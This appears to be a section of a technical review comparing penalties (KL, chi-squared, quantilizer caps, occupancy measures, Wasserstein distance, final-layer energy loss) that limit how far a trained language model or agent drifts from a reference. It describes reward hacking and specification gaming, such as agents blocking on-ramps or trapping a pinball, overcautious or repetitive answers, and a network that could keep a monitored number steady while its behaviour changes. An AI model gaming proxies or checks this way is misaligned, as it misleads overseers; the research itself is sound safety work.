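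*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilization when the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and is small on average under the base policy. The worst case puts all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor relative to the base policy. Given a cap on that factor, the agent should therefore raise every high-scoring action to the cap, as a quantilizer does.

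Best-of-n also satisfies a cap, since it never makes a response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. A quantilizer with the same cap gets slightly higher proxy reward. With a cap of M = 1,000 and normally distributed scores, sampling from the top 0.1% gains an average of 3.4 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for best-of-1,000.

KL understates how fast the worst case can worsen as n grows. When scores have no ties, the chi-squared of best-of-n is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2, so the bound on reward-model error grows like √n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this growth can happen by constructing cases where best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least about 0.17 ε√n, where ε is again the reward model's root-mean-square error. With ε at 0.01, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this shortfall from 0.017 to 0.17, while KL rises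 only from 3.6 to 8.2 nats.

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the hidden part of the goal can only make outcomes worse. Carey considers two other cases. If the hidden part could be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base policy has any guarantee. If there is a limit to how bad it could be but not to how good, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

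Carey also built quantilizers for three tasks with misleading proxy rewards by training networks to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. In Mountain Car, a car had to get up a hill to a finish line, but the proxy rewarded staying far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, which a player could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the true reward deducted points for doing so.

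Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it did. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. A trained network only approximates a quantilizer, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

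A cap on whole responses is also hard to impose when training a language model. A cap of 1.01 on every token compounds to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A cap doesn't make up for a bad reference either, since a cap of 200 lets a policy always do what the reference does one time in 200. Critics of quantilizers similarly object that a quantilizer picking from the top millionth is about as powerful as a perfect optimiser restricted to plans of 20 bits.

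### What an agent does and where it ends up

An agent that acts over many steps can change its situation, so a small difference in each action can lead to a very different outcome. Suppose that at each step the base policy has a 0.1% chance of making an irreversible mistake, and training raises this to 1%. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is only 0.014 nats per step. After 100 steps, 63% of the trained agents have made the mistake, compared with 10% under the base policy.

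*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure, μ_π(s, a), is the share of time it spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The average reward depends on the policy only through this distribution.

They assume that, under the base policy, the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation r greater than zero. Measuring each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations, they prove that

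true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. The proof applies the earlier chi-squared bound to the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. That part can add at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the proxy gain, and the remainder must be real.

With normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.9, best-of-16 raises proxy reward by 1.77 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.66 standard deviations. By best-of-64, chi-squared has grown to 31 and the theorem no longer guarantees any gain. But if the two rewards were jointly normal, the true gain would keep rising with n.

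Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and in a simulator of diabetes patients, it gave the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health. The fourth was a small grid where a robot earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered to it. The last was RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

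The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
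| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Comparing occupancy instead of actions made the largest difference in the glucose task. There, a policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changed its actions but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Replacing KL with chi-squared mattered much less, except in the tomato grid. In RLHF, the difference between the two divergences was 0.13, smaller than the 0.27 spread between seeds under KL.

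A single-turn chatbot writes only one response, so the two kinds of comparison are identical. The distinction matters for models that use tools or hold long conversations, where each action affects the model's next input.

Occupancy also takes extra computation to measure, because there is no formula for it. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and derive the density ratio from its predictions. A developer would also find it harder to choose the penalty strength than the table suggests, since its results use the strengths that scored best on the true reward. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires knowing r.

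### Counting similar words as close

All the measures so far treat any two different words as equally different. Suppose the reference names the animal in a picture as "cat" 97% of the time, and as "kitten", "dog" or "table" 1% of the time each. A policy that swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten" has a KL of 4.4 nats, and so does one that swaps "cat" and "table".

Wasserstein distance uses a cost c(y, y′) for replacing one word with another, and finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other:

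W(π, π_ref) = min E[c(y, y′)]

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing words y from π with words y′ from π_ref. If replacing "cat" with "kitten" costs 0.2 and replacing it with "table" costs 1, the two swaps have distances of at most 0.19 and 0.96.

The guarantee covers scores that change gradually with meaning. If a score never changes by more than L per unit of cost, its average changes by at most L × W. Many important scores change abruptly instead. Changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams may barely move the text in a model's space of word meanings, yet it could kill the patient.

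*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance as a penalty in RLHF. The penalty is applied at each token, and it weights each shift of probability between two tokens by how far apart they are in the reference model's embedding space, where words of similar meaning tend to lie close together. An exact calculation over the whole vocabulary would be far too slow, so the paper uses a smoothed version, the Sinkhorn distance, and considers only the most likely tokens and their nearest neighbours. With these approximations, each training step takes 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

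GPT-4 compared the results of each alternative penalty with those of the reverse KL penalty, using Gemma-2B models trained on summarisation and on dialogue. The strength of each penalty was tuned separately. A win rate above 0.5 means that GPT-4 preferred the results of the alternative penalty.

| Penalty | Summaries, win rate over KL | Dialogue, win rate over KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.608 | 0.616 |
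| Chi-squared | 0.540 | 0.344 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.204 | 0.424 |
| Forward KL | 0.040 | 0.564 |
| Total variation | 0.052 | 0.376 |

Wasserstein was the only penalty in the table that beat reverse KL on both tasks. Forward KL almost always lost on summaries but won slightly more often than not on dialogue, so results on one task don't reliably predict results on another. The ranking of the f-divergences may also partly reflect unstable training, which Na and colleagues observed outside a narrow range of penalty strengths.

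The advantage was smaller in a larger model. When Gemma-7B was trained on summaries, the Wasserstein version had a win rate of 0.712 against the 2-billion-parameter KL model, compared with 0.668 for the 7-billion-parameter KL model. In a direct comparison of the two 7-billion-parameter models, the Wasserstein version had a win rate of 0.532. If this test used 250 comparisons, as the main test did, the standard error would be about 0.03, so the difference could be due to chance.

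The method's performance also depends on how well it approximates the distance. With half as many approximation steps, its win rate on summaries fell from 0.608 to 0.328. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% on the first attempt with this method and 8.3% with KL.

During training on summaries, the KL and Wasserstein penalties mostly rose and fell together (correlation 0.917). Synonyms explain part of the gap between them, and the Wasserstein penalty was generally more lenient. It can still assign a large distance to harmless rewording, such as the same idea expressed in a different order, because it compares the next token given the same preceding text. Na and colleagues judged the models on answer quality and did not test whether a Wasserstein penalty preserves knowledge or calibration.

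### A measure from inside the network

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look at the model's activations instead of its output. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. They define the energy of a list as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, and a layer's energy loss as

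ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

where h_in is the list that enters the layer and h_out the one that leaves it. They average this over the tokens of a response.

Energy loss in the final layer rose steadily during RLHF in several open models. It rose most on responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking, such as repetitive or overcautious answers. The team therefore replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the difference in final-layer energy loss between the trained model and the SFT model on the same prompt.

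GPT-4 compared answers from a Llama3-8B model with this penalty to answers from one with a KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, it preferred the model with this penalty in 59% of comparisons, called 30% ties and preferred the KL model in 11%. On prompts designed to test harmlessness, the figures were 46%, 33% and 21%. The advantage was smaller with Llama2-7B, at 49%, 29% and 22% on the helpfulness prompts.

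Energy loss has weaker theoretical support than the other measures. Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers an upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. Lowering the limit need not lower the dependence, and a response can be relevant to its prompt and still be false or dangerous. Two models with the same energy loss can also behave differently, since the measure reduces thousands of activations to one number. A network trained with an energy-loss penalty might learn to keep that number steady while its behaviour changes.

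Other internal measures have done worse. In the ParityMNIST experiments, changes in activations predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

### The measures compared

Each measure below compares a trained model with a fixed reference. None of them can tell whether a change is an improvement.

| Measure | What it bounds | What it misses | How easily developers can estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
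| Reverse KL | The average of any thin-tailed quantity | Rare responses with extreme rewards or costs | Easily, from the log-ratios of sampled responses |
| Chi-squared | The average of any quantity with finite variance, including reward-model error | Quantities with infinite variance; the bound is too loose to help with long responses | With difficulty, since a few rare responses can supply almost all of it |
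| Density-ratio cap M | Any cost that is never negative, at M times its reference average | Lost benefits, and harms that are already common in the reference | Known in advance for best-of-n and quantilizers; sampling cannot confirm it for a trained network |
| Occupancy chi-squared | The average reward over all the situations an agent reaches | The same as chi-squared; adds nothing for single-turn chatbots | Only approximately, with a second network |
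| Wasserstein distance | The average of scores that change gradually with meaning | Small changes of wording with large effects | Approximately, for about 2.5% more training time |
| Final-layer energy loss | No direct limit on behaviour; under some conditions, how far a response can depend on its prompt | Any change in behaviour that leaves the energy loss the same | Easily, with access to the model's activations |
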